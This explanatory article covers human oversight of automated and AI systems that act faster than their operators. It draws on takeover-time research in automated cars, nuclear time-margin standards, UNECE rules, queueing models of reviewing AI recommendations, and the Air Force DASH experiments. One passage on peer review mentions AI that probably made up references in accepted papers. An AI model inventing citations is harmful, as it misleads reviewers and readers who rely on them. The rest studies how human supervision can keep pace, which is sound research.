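# Human-machine teaming with AI systems that act faster than their operators

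## What human-machine teaming and human-systems integration mean

Human-machine teaming is the joint work of people and machines on one task. Engineers and psychologists studied it long before modern AI, but it has become urgent because many AI systems now act, or recommend actions, faster than the people responsible for them can follow. Process plants already had this problem in the early 1980s. A computer continuously adjusted the plant, weighing more variables than anyone could keep in mind, while an operator watched the displays to check that the computer was working properly. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, called this monitoring an impossible task. Where engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer makes it faster and by more exact criteria than a person can, so the operator cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules. The operator can only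 judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and that judgement is hard to rely on if the owners bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job.

### Teams and tools

In *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) set three conditions for a team: its people and machines must pursue the same goal, must all affect the current state of the problem, and must coordinate their actions. They wrote for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, and the Pentagon's AI office uses the same conditions in its framework for testing people and machines together. A tool doesn't meet these conditions because it handles inputs rather than goals, needs a direct instruction before it acts, and completes only its assigned function.

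Wojton and colleagues give the example of a search for survivors in a collapsed building. A drone flies overhead and alerts a robot on the ground when it finds someone. The robot pulls the survivor from the rubble and brings them to a human medic. Drone, robot and medic serve one goal, each changes the situation, and each acts on what the others report. If a rescuer and a machine each took half of the site and had no contact, they would still share a goal and both change the situation. But Wojton and colleagues would not count them as a team, because neither adjusts to the other.

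Coordination is the condition most at risk when one member is very fast, because a person has to notice what the machine has done and respond while the response still matters. A medic has time to do this with a drone that finds a survivor every ten minutes, but not with one that redraws the whole search plan several times a second. The medic would have to coordinate with the faster drone some other way, such as by deciding beforehand which injuries take priority.

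### Human-systems integration

Human-systems integration is the work of designing, testing and sustaining a system so that the people who use it can do their tasks effectively and safely. Screens and controls are its most visible part. In *Is the machine a partner or a tool?*, Boy (2022) also lists training, workforce planning, maintenance, safety, occupational health and the organisation around the machine, and treats human-AI teaming as part of this wider discipline.

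Human-systems integration is broad because operators fail for reasons that no display can fix. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant whose operators would turn off the automatic control at night and run the process by hand unless a manager stayed to watch. She described the job of minding such a plant as very boring but very responsible, with no opportunity to keep up the skills that the responsibility requires. The Patriot, a US Army air-defence missile system, has a history of firing on friendly forces. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, recount that the Army admitted after an investigation that training standards were missing, procedures for autonomous operation were unclear, and operators commonly lost awareness of the aircraft they were tracking. Better screens might have helped operators keep track of aircraft, but they would not have supplied the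 training standards or clarified the procedures.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role when a machine acts. A human in the loop must approve an action before the machine can take it. A human on the loop watches the machine act by itself and can stop it. A human out of the loop has no input into what the machine does. The phrases are common in the debate over autonomous weapons, but Tsamados and colleagues point out that no one has yet fully explained what each involves in practice.

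An older scale makes finer distinctions, with ten levels of automation. It comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The loop positions in the last column are approximate and are not part of the original scale.

| Level | What the computer does | Human position |
|---|---|---|
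| 1 | Carries out a job that the person has worked out completely | In the loop |
| 2 | Helps to find the options | In the loop |
| 3 | Helps to find the options and suggests one | In the loop |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the person may or may not take | In the loop |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it | On the loop |
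| 7 | Does the whole job, then reports what it did | Out of the loop |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if the person asks | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides what to report | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job, and whether to report it at all | Out of the loop |

An operator who does nothing blocks the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6. At level 6, the operator's ability to stop the action therefore depends on how much time they have. In the 1978 version of the scale, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". The later version in Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives the person only "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Neither version specifies how long that time should be. If the operator has two seconds to veto an action but needs ten to understand it, the system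 is still at level 6 on paper, but in practice the operator finds out what it did only afterward, as at level 7.

The scale has drawn much criticism. Tsamados and colleagues note that there is no proper guidance on how to apply it in different settings, and that even its creators came to rely on it less. Shneiderman calls it "mind-limiting" because a single line from human control to computer control implies that more of one must mean less of the other. He treats them as two separate dimensions and wants designers to aim high on both. A phone camera, for example, sets focus and exposure by itself, while the photographer still decides what to photograph and when. The ten levels remain useful for describing who must act, and by when, for something to happen or not to happen.

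Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, kept the levels but applied them separately to four stages of a task (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting) instead of to a whole system. The drone in the collapsed building might choose where to look with no human input, while the medic alone decides whom to treat first. A claim that a human is in the loop may therefore be true of the decision but not of the analysis behind it. An operator who approves every action, for example, may be choosing among options that a machine has already searched for, filtered and ranked faster than anyone could follow. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do as well as relieving them of work.

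Military writers call much the same sequence the observe-orient-decide-act loop, which the US Air Force officer John Boyd developed from his thinking about air combat. Each side observes the situation, makes sense of it, decides and acts, then repeats the loop as the situation changes. The side that completes the loop faster forces the other to respond to a situation that no longer exists. *Algorithms in the court*, a study of how fair people find automated judging, draws on a version of the four stages named after Boyd's verbs. The loop helps to explain why people accept machines that act faster than they do. Once machines observe, orient and act in a fraction of a second, the human decision becomes the slowest step, and a commander who fears a faster opponent has a reason to remove it.

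A supervisor does more than watch for faults. Tsamados and colleagues list Sheridan's five roles for the supervisor of an automatic system: planning the task, teaching the computer the plan, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the result. A fast machine leaves less time for monitoring and intervening, but its speed does not affect planning and teaching because they happen before it starts.

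### What the operator has to know

An operator needs situation awareness to intervene well. The usual definition, from the engineer Mica Endsley, covers perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and foreseeing what comes next. This awareness takes time to build. Bainbridge described operators of manually controlled plants who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must suddenly take over from an automatic system has no time for this and has to act on minimal information.

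A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works, used to predict what it will do. Members of a good team have mental models of each other as well as of the task. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US research review focused mainly on military use, says that shared models allow team members to anticipate one another's needs and actions. It is hard for people to model AI systems and for AI systems to model people. Tsamados and colleagues think a shared mental model is arguably the most complicated requirement to meet with foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots and agents, because operators cannot readily interpret or predict them.

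### Bainbridge's ironies

Much of this goes back to Bainbridge's short 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which describes several ways that automation produces the direct opposite of what people would expect. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable try to remove the operator, but they leave that person the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which are often the hardest part of the job. Skills also fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months watching a screen may overcorrect on taking control and make the process oscillate around its target. This happens at the worst time, because the need for manual control usually means that something has already gone wrong.

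Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Automatic alarms can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Having operators keep a written log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An AI system that produces a flood of alerts or recommendations creates a different problem, and the vigilance experiments are weak evidence about it because they concern quiet displays.

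Two of her conclusions concern speed. If a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods, and at a rate, that the person can follow, even when that is technically less efficient. If a failure unfolds within a few seconds and without warning, a reliable automatic response is necessary, however expensive. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Her paper argues from studies of process control and aviation and reports no experiment of its own, but its reasoning does not depend on the technology of the time. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies her idea to her own field, looking for places where the study of people at work has worsened the problems it set out to solve.

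### Teammate or tool

People disagree about whether a machine should be called a teammate, and Shneiderman thinks it should not. In a 2021 argument that the National Academies' committee considered, he asked whether designers can deliver the perfect teammate the word implies, or whether users will end up "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers names such as supertools, tele-bots and active appliances, which make clear that the machine serves human goals and that people remain in control.

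The committee agreed that the objection had merit but kept the word. It argued that a soldier depends on a helmet or a map, but a map does not adjust to the soldier, whereas an AI system can have a role that interlocks with a person's and some independence in carrying it out. Team members need not be human, since armed forces have long worked with dogs and other animals, and they need not have equal authority or responsibility. The committee's main reason was practical: people who think in terms of a team will ask what each member must know, communicate and do to back up the others, and the need for such coordination grows as machines become more capable. It conceded that the AI of 2022 fell substantially short of being a good teammate. It also thought that a human-AI team would outperform people or machines alone only if the people could understand and predict the system, trust it appropriately,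 make accurate decisions from its output, and control it in time.

Kim and Hutto (2025), at the Georgia Tech Research Institute, go further and describe people and AI as "near-peer partners". Tsamados and colleagues favour teaming because supervision is failing, as AI systems process data at a speed and scale that people cannot monitor, interpret and correct in time. But they acknowledge that research on teaming has focused more on performance than on human control, and calling a supervisor a teammate does not help them keep up with the system. Shneiderman's worry looks strongest here, since the word "teammate" may hide this problem. The committee's list of conditions offers some protection, because evaluators can check those conditions whatever the machine is called.

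Loose use of the word "team" has already caused trouble in research. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers by features such as how far the members depended on each other, who led, and how long the team lasted. They found five kinds of team, ranging from an AI assistant to groups whose members work more as equals. In one study, a person and an AI used facial recognition to admit permitted staff to a building. In another, two people and an AI took reconnaissance photographs on a simulated flight. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings carry over safely from one kind of team to another, so readers need a description of the team studied before they apply a result elsewhere.

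## How much time a supervisor needs and how much the machine leaves

Time available runs from the first sign that the operator must act to the moment when acting no longer helps. Time required is how long the operator takes to notice that sign, understand it, decide what to do and do it. Time margin is time available minus time required. In the earlier example of an operator with two seconds to veto an action that takes ten to understand, the margin is minus eight seconds. When the margin is negative, supervision fails, even if the operator is skilled and paying attention.

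The time available to a supervisor is easy to overestimate. If a car travelling at 130 km/h warns its driver seven seconds before it would hit a stationary lorry, it still needs about 80 metres to stop, even with hard braking at 8 metres per second squared. Unless there is room to steer round the lorry, the driver must brake within about 4.7 seconds of the warning to avoid a crash. Braking later only reduces the speed of impact. Driving researchers usually define the "time budget" as the whole interval from the warning to the collision, or to the point where the automation stops working, so their figures tend to overstate how long the driver has to act.

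### The parts of the time required

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes a driver's takeover as a sequence of perceiving a signal, making sense of it, choosing a response, moving hands and feet into position, and then steering or braking. Nuclear engineers use only two stages, diagnosis time for working out whether to act and deciding to do so, and implementation time for the physical work. Both processes can be divided into noticing, understanding, deciding and acting.

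| Part | A driver whose car requests a takeover | A nuclear crew responding to a fire |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Hears the request and looks up | Sees the alarm in the control room |
| Understanding | Works out what the traffic is doing | Confirms the fire and finds its location |
| Deciding | Chooses between braking and steering | Finds the right procedure and settles on an action |
| Acting | Puts down the phone, takes the wheel, steers or brakes | Sends a worker, who collects tools, walks to the valve, turns it and checks the result |

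A better alert mostly helps people notice sooner. In the few experiments that compared them, drivers took over about 1.4 seconds sooner after a sound or a vibration than after a purely visual request. Understanding the situation is harder to speed up and harder to observe from outside. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites studies in which drivers took about the same time to get physically ready to drive whatever was happening on the road, perhaps because getting ready is largely a reflex. A car that checks only for hands on the wheel may therefore register a takeover before the driver knows why the alarm sounded.

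Liang and colleagues prefer to stop timing at the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. Even then, the driver has only begun to deal with the hazard. The share of time each part takes also depends on the job. Someone who reviews many machine recommendations may need a lot of time to understand them but hardly any to act.

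### How nuclear regulators compare the two times

For decades, nuclear regulators have compared the time operators need with the time available to them. In the 1970s, some American reactors relied on their operators to rearrange the emergency cooling by hand after a pipe broke, and the size of the break determined how long the operators had. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission identified the general problem in 1978. According to its *Item B-17*, it wanted a time criterion for operator actions that mattered to safety and a way to determine when an automatic system had to act instead.

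The American Nuclear Society wrote such criteria into a standard. The first edition, ANSI/ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), used minimum response times to determine whether designers could leave an action to an operator or had to automate it. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a later conference paper, describes the time margins in that edition as conservative. The next edition, ANSI/ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), specifies times that a design must meet "to receive credit in the safety analysis" for operator actions. Credit means that the analysis may count an operator's action as helping to control an accident. Without it, the designers have to show that the plant stays safe when the operator does nothing. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's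 *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how a plant should validate and track its time requirements.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses a simpler threshold in *Early initiation of safety systems*. Engineered safety systems should keep a facility within safe limits for about 30 minutes after the first indication of trouble, without anyone having to start, adjust or switch one off.

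NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) sets out a full comparison of the time workers need and the time they have during fires at nuclear plants licensed before 1979. Fire rules require these plants to protect their backup equipment with barriers, or with a combination of distance, detectors and sprinklers. Some plant owners wanted to rely instead on workers who would leave the control room and, for example, open a valve by hand. The NRC's staff needed a way to judge whether the workers would act in time.

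The plant first estimates the time available, from the cue for the action to the damage that would follow without it. This estimate depends on the physics of the reactor and on the fire, which may disable equipment at once or smoulder for some time. A crew then carries out the action as realistically as possible, and the plant times everything from the first alarm to the check that the valve has moved. If the crew's time fits within the time available, the action is feasible. It is reliable only if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high rate of success, so a crew that succeeds in one attempt out of three has shown only that the action is feasible.

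To show that an action is reliable, the plant needs spare time for whatever the trial run left out. The NRC lists locked doors, stiff handwheels, smoke, heat, breathing masks that obscure the view, and a worker being on the far side of the plant when the fire starts. A panel of experts that met in 2004 concluded that doubling the demonstrated time would reasonably cover these delays, so an action that took a crew 12 minutes would need 24 minutes available. The NRC doesn't require this factor of two, which comes from a rulemaking effort it later dropped. Its guide includes the factor mainly to show how the panel reasoned.

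If the times do not fit, the plant can store tools closer to the valve or add staff. Otherwise it has to replace the manual action with other protection for the equipment, such as fire barriers and automatic suppression. The guide also warns that a yes-or-no calculation may not be possible when an action is complicated and the time available is "tens of minutes, at most", which is still far longer than the seconds that many supervisors of fast AI systems have.

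The burden of proof carries over to other machines. A human safeguard gets no credit until someone has timed real people performing it, and a developer who says that a person can always step in could be asked for the same evidence. However, the method depends on engineers being able to list the important emergencies in advance and calculate how each will unfold. For a machine that learned its behaviour from data, estimating the time available may be harder than timing the people.

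### Why the average misleads

Reaction times have a hard lower limit but no clear upper one, so their distribution has a long tail on the slow side. Nobody takes over in a tenth of a second, but a few people take five times as long as everyone else. A lognormal curve, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve, often describes such data well.

As an invented illustration, suppose that drivers' takeover times are lognormal with a median of 3 seconds and a spread (sigma) of 0.5. The mean is then 3.4 seconds, and a limit of 5 seconds seems to leave the average driver 1.6 seconds to spare. The share of drivers who miss a limit of L seconds is

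1 − Φ( ln(L / 3) / 0.5 )

where Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For a 5-second limit, the logarithm of 5/3 is 0.51, and dividing by 0.5 gives 1.02. About 15% of a bell curve lies above that value, so about 15% of drivers are too late. For a 10-second limit, the same steps give 2.41 and about 0.8%. Nuclear analysts use the same calculation: Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* gives this formula for the chance that a crew fails to respond in time, after subtracting the time needed for the physical work.

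In the last column of the table, the median is still 3 seconds but the spread is wider, at 0.8, as might happen if some drivers watched the road while others read or dozed.

| Time limit | Too late, spread 0.5 | Too late, spread 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 50% | 50% |
| 5 seconds | 15% | 26% |
| 7 seconds | 4.5% | 14% |
| 10 seconds | 0.8% | 6.6% |
| 15 seconds | 0.06% | 2.2% |

Medians alone would not distinguish these two groups of drivers, even though one group misses the 10-second limit eight times as often as the other. Even a 0.8% failure rate would mean 800 late responses a day in a fleet that issues 100,000 takeover requests a day.

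The time available also varies. If it too is lognormal, with a median of 10 seconds and a spread of 0.5, and is independent of how quickly the driver responds, the two spreads combine to 0.71 (the square root of 0.5² + 0.5²). The share of negative margins then rises from 0.8% to about 4.4%, though the typical driver still has 7 seconds to spare. This calculation ignores the fact that real drivers hurry when they have less time.

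### Measured takeovers in automated cars

Research on automated driving has produced many measurements, most of them from simulators. The usual scale of driving automation comes from the standards body SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the driver may do something else but must take over on request.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, first reviewed 25 earlier papers. On average, the request to take over came 6.4 seconds before a critical event, and drivers responded in 3.0 seconds. Most of the papers tested emergencies, and Eriksson and Stanton doubted that these figures suited routine handovers, such as leaving a motorway. They then put 26 people aged 20 to 52 in a driving simulator at 70 mph. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice and a dashboard symbol asked the driver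 to take over or hand control back, and the driver could wait until it felt safe to comply. In one condition the drivers had nothing else to do, and in another they read a magazine.

Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, reports a median takeover time of about 4.6 seconds, with a range of 2.0 to 25.8 seconds. When drivers were reading, the median rose to 6.1 seconds and the range was 3.2 to 21.0 seconds, so even the fastest reader would not have taken over within the 3 seconds of warning given in several earlier experiments. In the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton urged designers to allow for the full range of times "rather than limiting parameters to mean or median transition times".

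These times reflect more than the drivers' ability. A driver who took 25 seconds may have been waiting for a gap in traffic, since nothing forced a quicker response, so the experiment probably overestimates how long an emergency takeover takes. It probably underestimates how long a takeover would take after, say, two quiet hours on a motorway, because the drivers were fairly young and received a request of some kind at least every 45 seconds, which gave them little chance to lose attention.

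In a follow-up on real roads, *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017), 12 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot on two English motorways while an experimenter in the back seat controlled the takeover requests. The median takeover time was 3.1 seconds, against 4.6 in the simulator, and the slowest was 15.4 seconds. These drivers had received extra training and had a safety driver beside them, which may explain part of the difference. Eriksson and colleagues also report strong correlations between simulator and road times, which they take as a sign that simulators are valid for this research. That evidence is weaker than it sounds because they sorted both sets of times from fastest to slowest before correlating them, and any two lists sorted this way will rise together.

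The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues is much larger, covering 129 studies, 4,556 participants and 520 average takeover times. The averages ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and their overall mean was 2.72 seconds. Comparisons within studies, which hold other conditions constant, show what moves the figure:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
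| Having more time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Having the eyes closed (few studies) | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Traffic nearby (few studies) | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Taking over for a second time | 1.00 second faster |
| Receiving a takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 seconds faster |

Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time. The longest average takeover time, almost 20 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues therefore want future research to separate drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so. A mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds does not show that 3 seconds is enough, since many of the drivers were rushing, and rushed drivers tend to take over badly.

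Zhang and colleagues also found that the average takeover time and the spread around it rose together, with a correlation of 0.82. Conditions that slow the typical driver by a second are likely to slow the slowest drivers by more. Their analysis used the average of each group, so it cannot show how long the slowest individuals took. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

Later research has focused less on the average takeover time and more on the margin to add to it. Liang and colleagues found that the 7-second warning common in experiments may be too short for most drivers in realistic conditions, while recommendations across the literature run from 5 to 15 seconds. They propose that the car should predict how long the individual driver will take and add a buffer. From published recommendations, they calculated a mean buffer of 6.0 seconds on top of a mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds.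 On these averages, designers who aim for a safe and comfortable takeover should allow more than three times as long as the driver needs to start steering or braking.

Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which longer warnings improve results up to a point and then worsen them, because a driver who sees no danger may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Drivers also differ in how much warning they prefer, and in one study older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. The buffer figure is only a rough guide, since it comes from a small set of studies with different speeds, hazards and definitions of success. An adaptive warning also needs a car that can predict its driver's response and detect hazards early enough to leave time for that response.

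Cars do not always request a takeover early enough. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two real vehicles in situations at the limits of what their systems could handle. When the cars drifted out of their lane, one requested a takeover an average of 0.56 seconds before crossing the line, and the other 0.47 seconds before. With the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, a driver who waited for the request would have been more than two seconds too late. Even when driving manually, an alert driver takes about a second to react to a sudden event, so no improvement in the driver could close that gap.

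### The ten-second rule and what comes after it

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum where governments agree common rules for vehicles. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself in its lane on a motorway and the driver may attend to other things. The regulation has 57 parties, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157*.

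The system has to recognise every situation in which it must return control, and then issue a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. The car keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre at least 10 seconds after the demand started. It slows to a stop with its hazard lights flashing, unless the driver takes over first. After a severe fault, the car may start this manoeuvre at once, so the driver cannot count on the full 10 seconds.

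Ten seconds is a defensible figure. Most measured averages fall well below it, and one of the earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues discuss judged it adequate. But the slowest drivers in both of Eriksson's experiments took longer. Under the rule, the car stops by itself if the driver doesn't respond in time. This is far safer than a car that just stops steering, though a stationary car on a motorway is also dangerous.

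The rule has become harder to satisfy as the permitted speed has risen. The original limit was 60 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. A 2022 amendment, UNECE's *UN R157* (2022), raised it to 130 km/h and added provisions for changing lanes. A car covers about 170 metres in 10 seconds at 60 km/h and about 360 metres at 130 km/h, so at the higher speed it has to detect an obstacle or a gap in the lane markings more than twice as far ahead to give the same warning.

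Newer rules go further and allow for cars without a person ready to take over, so there is no one to warn. On 24 June 2026 the UNECE forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. They are a global technical regulation and a parallel UN Regulation, No. 185. The proposal for No. 185, UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers. The software firm AUTOCRYPT notes in *The UN GTR for ADS* that the global technical regulation includes vehicles that can operate without a person on standby, known as a fallback user.

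For such a vehicle, there is no human time margin to calculate. The manufacturer must make a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and run a safety management system (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The 1984 nuclear standard similarly separated actions that people have time to perform from those a machine must perform. Automatic collision avoidance applies the same division to a single manoeuvre, braking or steering without waiting for a person.

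### Why people need more time as machines improve

A more capable machine should need help less often, but the person is likely to be slower to give it. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* collects figures from several experiments on sudden braking. People driving by hand took about 1 second to respond. Those using cruise control that kept its distance from the car ahead took 2.1 seconds, and those who also had automated steering took 2.5 seconds. The figure for manual driving comes from different studies, so the comparison is rough. In a 1997 experiment, more than a third of drivers did not regain control at all when this kind of cruise control failed.

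Zhang and colleagues found a similar increase at higher levels of automation, with takeovers averaging 2.14 seconds at Level 2 and 2.80 seconds at Level 3 and above. Part of the gap arises because Level 3 experiments more often gave drivers something else to do and more time to respond. Higher automation was still associated with slower takeovers after their statistical model accounted for urgency, handheld devices and visual tasks. Drivers responded one second faster the second time they took over, but a more capable car gives them fewer chances to practise outside training drills.

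Disengaging is a reasonable response to a machine that rarely needs anyone. A driver who has watched a car steer correctly for 500 hours learns that watching achieves nothing and has little reason to do it instead of using a phone. Rules can partly counter this. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers assistance systems that leave the driver responsible, requires the car to monitor whether the driver is still engaged and to issue warnings if not. However, it is easier to check whether drivers are looking at the road than whether they are thinking about it.

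Endsley had shown that people can lose awareness of a situation even while they are watching it. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris gave people navigation decisions to make with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that recommends or makes choices from stored rules. Those with more automation understood the situation less well and were slower to decide once the system failed. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the shift from active to passive processing, in which people who only receive an answer miss the understanding that comes from working it out. Keeping some control over the decision helped preserve that understanding.

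*From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) calls the wider pattern the automation conundrum. As designers add automation and make it more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to know what they need to know and less able to take over when they must. This happens because the reliability that makes a system useful also leads people to stop paying attention to it.

Much of the support for the conundrum comes from *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues. They ranked automated systems by how far the automation extended through Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages of a task and how much it did at each stage. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall. But when the automation failed, people who had more of it performed worse and had lower situation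 awareness. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The harm seemed most likely to appear when the machine went from helping people analyse information to choosing the action for them.

Eighteen experiments are a modest base for such a general claim, and many of them used simplified laboratory tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning tested the claim in a more demanding setting, with licensed operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear plant. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports that the expected pattern did not appear. They suggest that results from simple tasks may not carry over to trained crews doing complex work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same year that the study did not properly test the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automation fails.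 In 2018, Jamieson and Skraaning had also questioned whether ranking systems by level of automation gives designers useful guidance, since two systems at the same level can place quite different demands on their operators.

The conundrum is disputed, but it is better supported for some supervisors than for others. Drivers are mostly untrained, often alone and, at Level 3, free to look away, and takeover studies show that they respond more slowly. A nuclear crew trains together, follows written procedures and shares the work of watching, so it may well stay aware at higher levels of automation than a driver could. A lightly trained person supervising an AI system alone seems more like a driver than a nuclear crew, though this is an inference from working conditions, not a finding.

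Despite the conundrum, better automation can still make people safer overall. In the invented example above, suppose that an improved car cuts the number of takeover requests from 1,000 to 100, while its drivers' growing inattention widens the spread of their response times from 0.5 to 0.8. The number of takeovers that miss a 10-second limit falls from about 8 to about 7. The car needs help one-tenth as often, but missed takeovers fall by less than a fifth because its drivers have become much less ready to respond.

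## Checking recommendations that arrive faster than people can review them

A driver who has to take over from a car faces one urgent decision. People who check a machine's recommendations may face no urgent decision at all and still fall behind, because the recommendations arrive faster than anyone can read them. Whether they can keep up depends on their load:

load = arrival rate × review time ÷ number of reviewers

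Suppose that software produces 90 recommendations an hour and each takes two minutes to check. That makes three hours of reviewing for every hour the software runs. Four reviewers can keep up, because each has a load of 0.75, or 45 minutes of work per hour. Two reviewers each have a load of 1.5. If they keep taking two minutes per review, the backlog grows by 30 recommendations an hour and reaches 240 by the end of an eight-hour shift. To avoid a backlog, they would have to cut each review to 80 seconds.

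Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use the same ratio in a mathematical model of a team that reviews AI drafts. In their model, waits grow without limit once the load reaches 1. Delays start well before that, because recommendations arrive unevenly and some take longer to check than others. The average wait before anyone looks at a recommendation is

load / (1 − load) × (1 + c²) / 2 × average review time

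where c² measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). The table applies the formula to one reviewer who takes 30 seconds on average, with c² equal to 1.

| Load | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 seconds |
| 0.8 | 2 minutes |
| 0.9 | 4.5 minutes |
| 0.95 | 9.5 minutes |
| 1 or more | Grows without limit |

A reviewer with a load of 0.9 can keep up on average, but a recommendation that is useful for only three minutes will often expire before they read it.

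Shorter reviews prevent the backlog but let more errors through. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that reviewers catch the easiest errors in the first minutes, catch fewer and fewer as the review continues, and never catch some errors. If a 30-second review catches 80% of the errors that reviewing can catch, their formula implies that a 3-second review catches about 15%. Even 15% may be too high, since a person may need the first few seconds to read the recommendation.

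Missed errors then add to the load, because someone has to fix them later. In the main example in *Queue & AI*, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, a person spends half an hour checking a draft, but 15% of drafts come back with an error that takes more than two hours to fix. The average time per task falls from 60 minutes to 51, but the times vary much more, which lengthens queues. With one task arriving every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it. With nine tasks every ten hours, when the manual team is close to overload, AI cuts the wait from about 5 hours to about 3. AI can relieve an overloaded team only if checking and repairs together take less time than doing the work by hand.

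The model also predicts that busy reviewers will check less. It is worth checking a draft only if the chance of an error in it exceeds

θ / (κK)

where θ is the cost of keeping everything else in the queue waiting, κ is how quickly reviewing removes errors, and K is the cost of an error that gets through. A longer queue raises θ and so raises the threshold. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, risky drafts become more common and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer would then pass a draft with a 30% chance of error without examining it. This is a theoretical result, with no data from real reviewers. It suggests that telling people to be more careful will do little while the queue stays as long as it is, because in the model they are already making sensible use of their time.

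Academic peer review shows some signs of overload. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), AI wrote an estimated 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. At two other computing conferences in 2025, about one in twenty accepted papers had passed review with at least two references that an AI had probably made up. Neither figure measures how busy the reviewers were, but both are what one would expect where anyone can submit, AI makes papers easy to produce, and the number of qualified reviewers grows slowly.

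### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force ran three Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) in Las Vegas, which produced figures on how fast AI recommendations can arrive. Companies and a team of military programmers built AI tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. The battle managers then tried the tools in simulated combat. Each sprint covered one of the 52 decisions into which the Air Force divides the work of command.

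In the first round, the tools helped staff work out what they could do about a given target or unit. US and Canadian personnel ran one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. They made decisions seven times faster with the tools, and an Air Force colonel described the machines' errors as on a par with human error, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

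DASH 2, in July 2025, tested software for choosing the best available weapon for a target. Six companies and the military team had two weeks to write their software. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the machines made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options for roughly 20 problems in one hour, or about 300 options per problem. Their accuracy was "on par with human performance".

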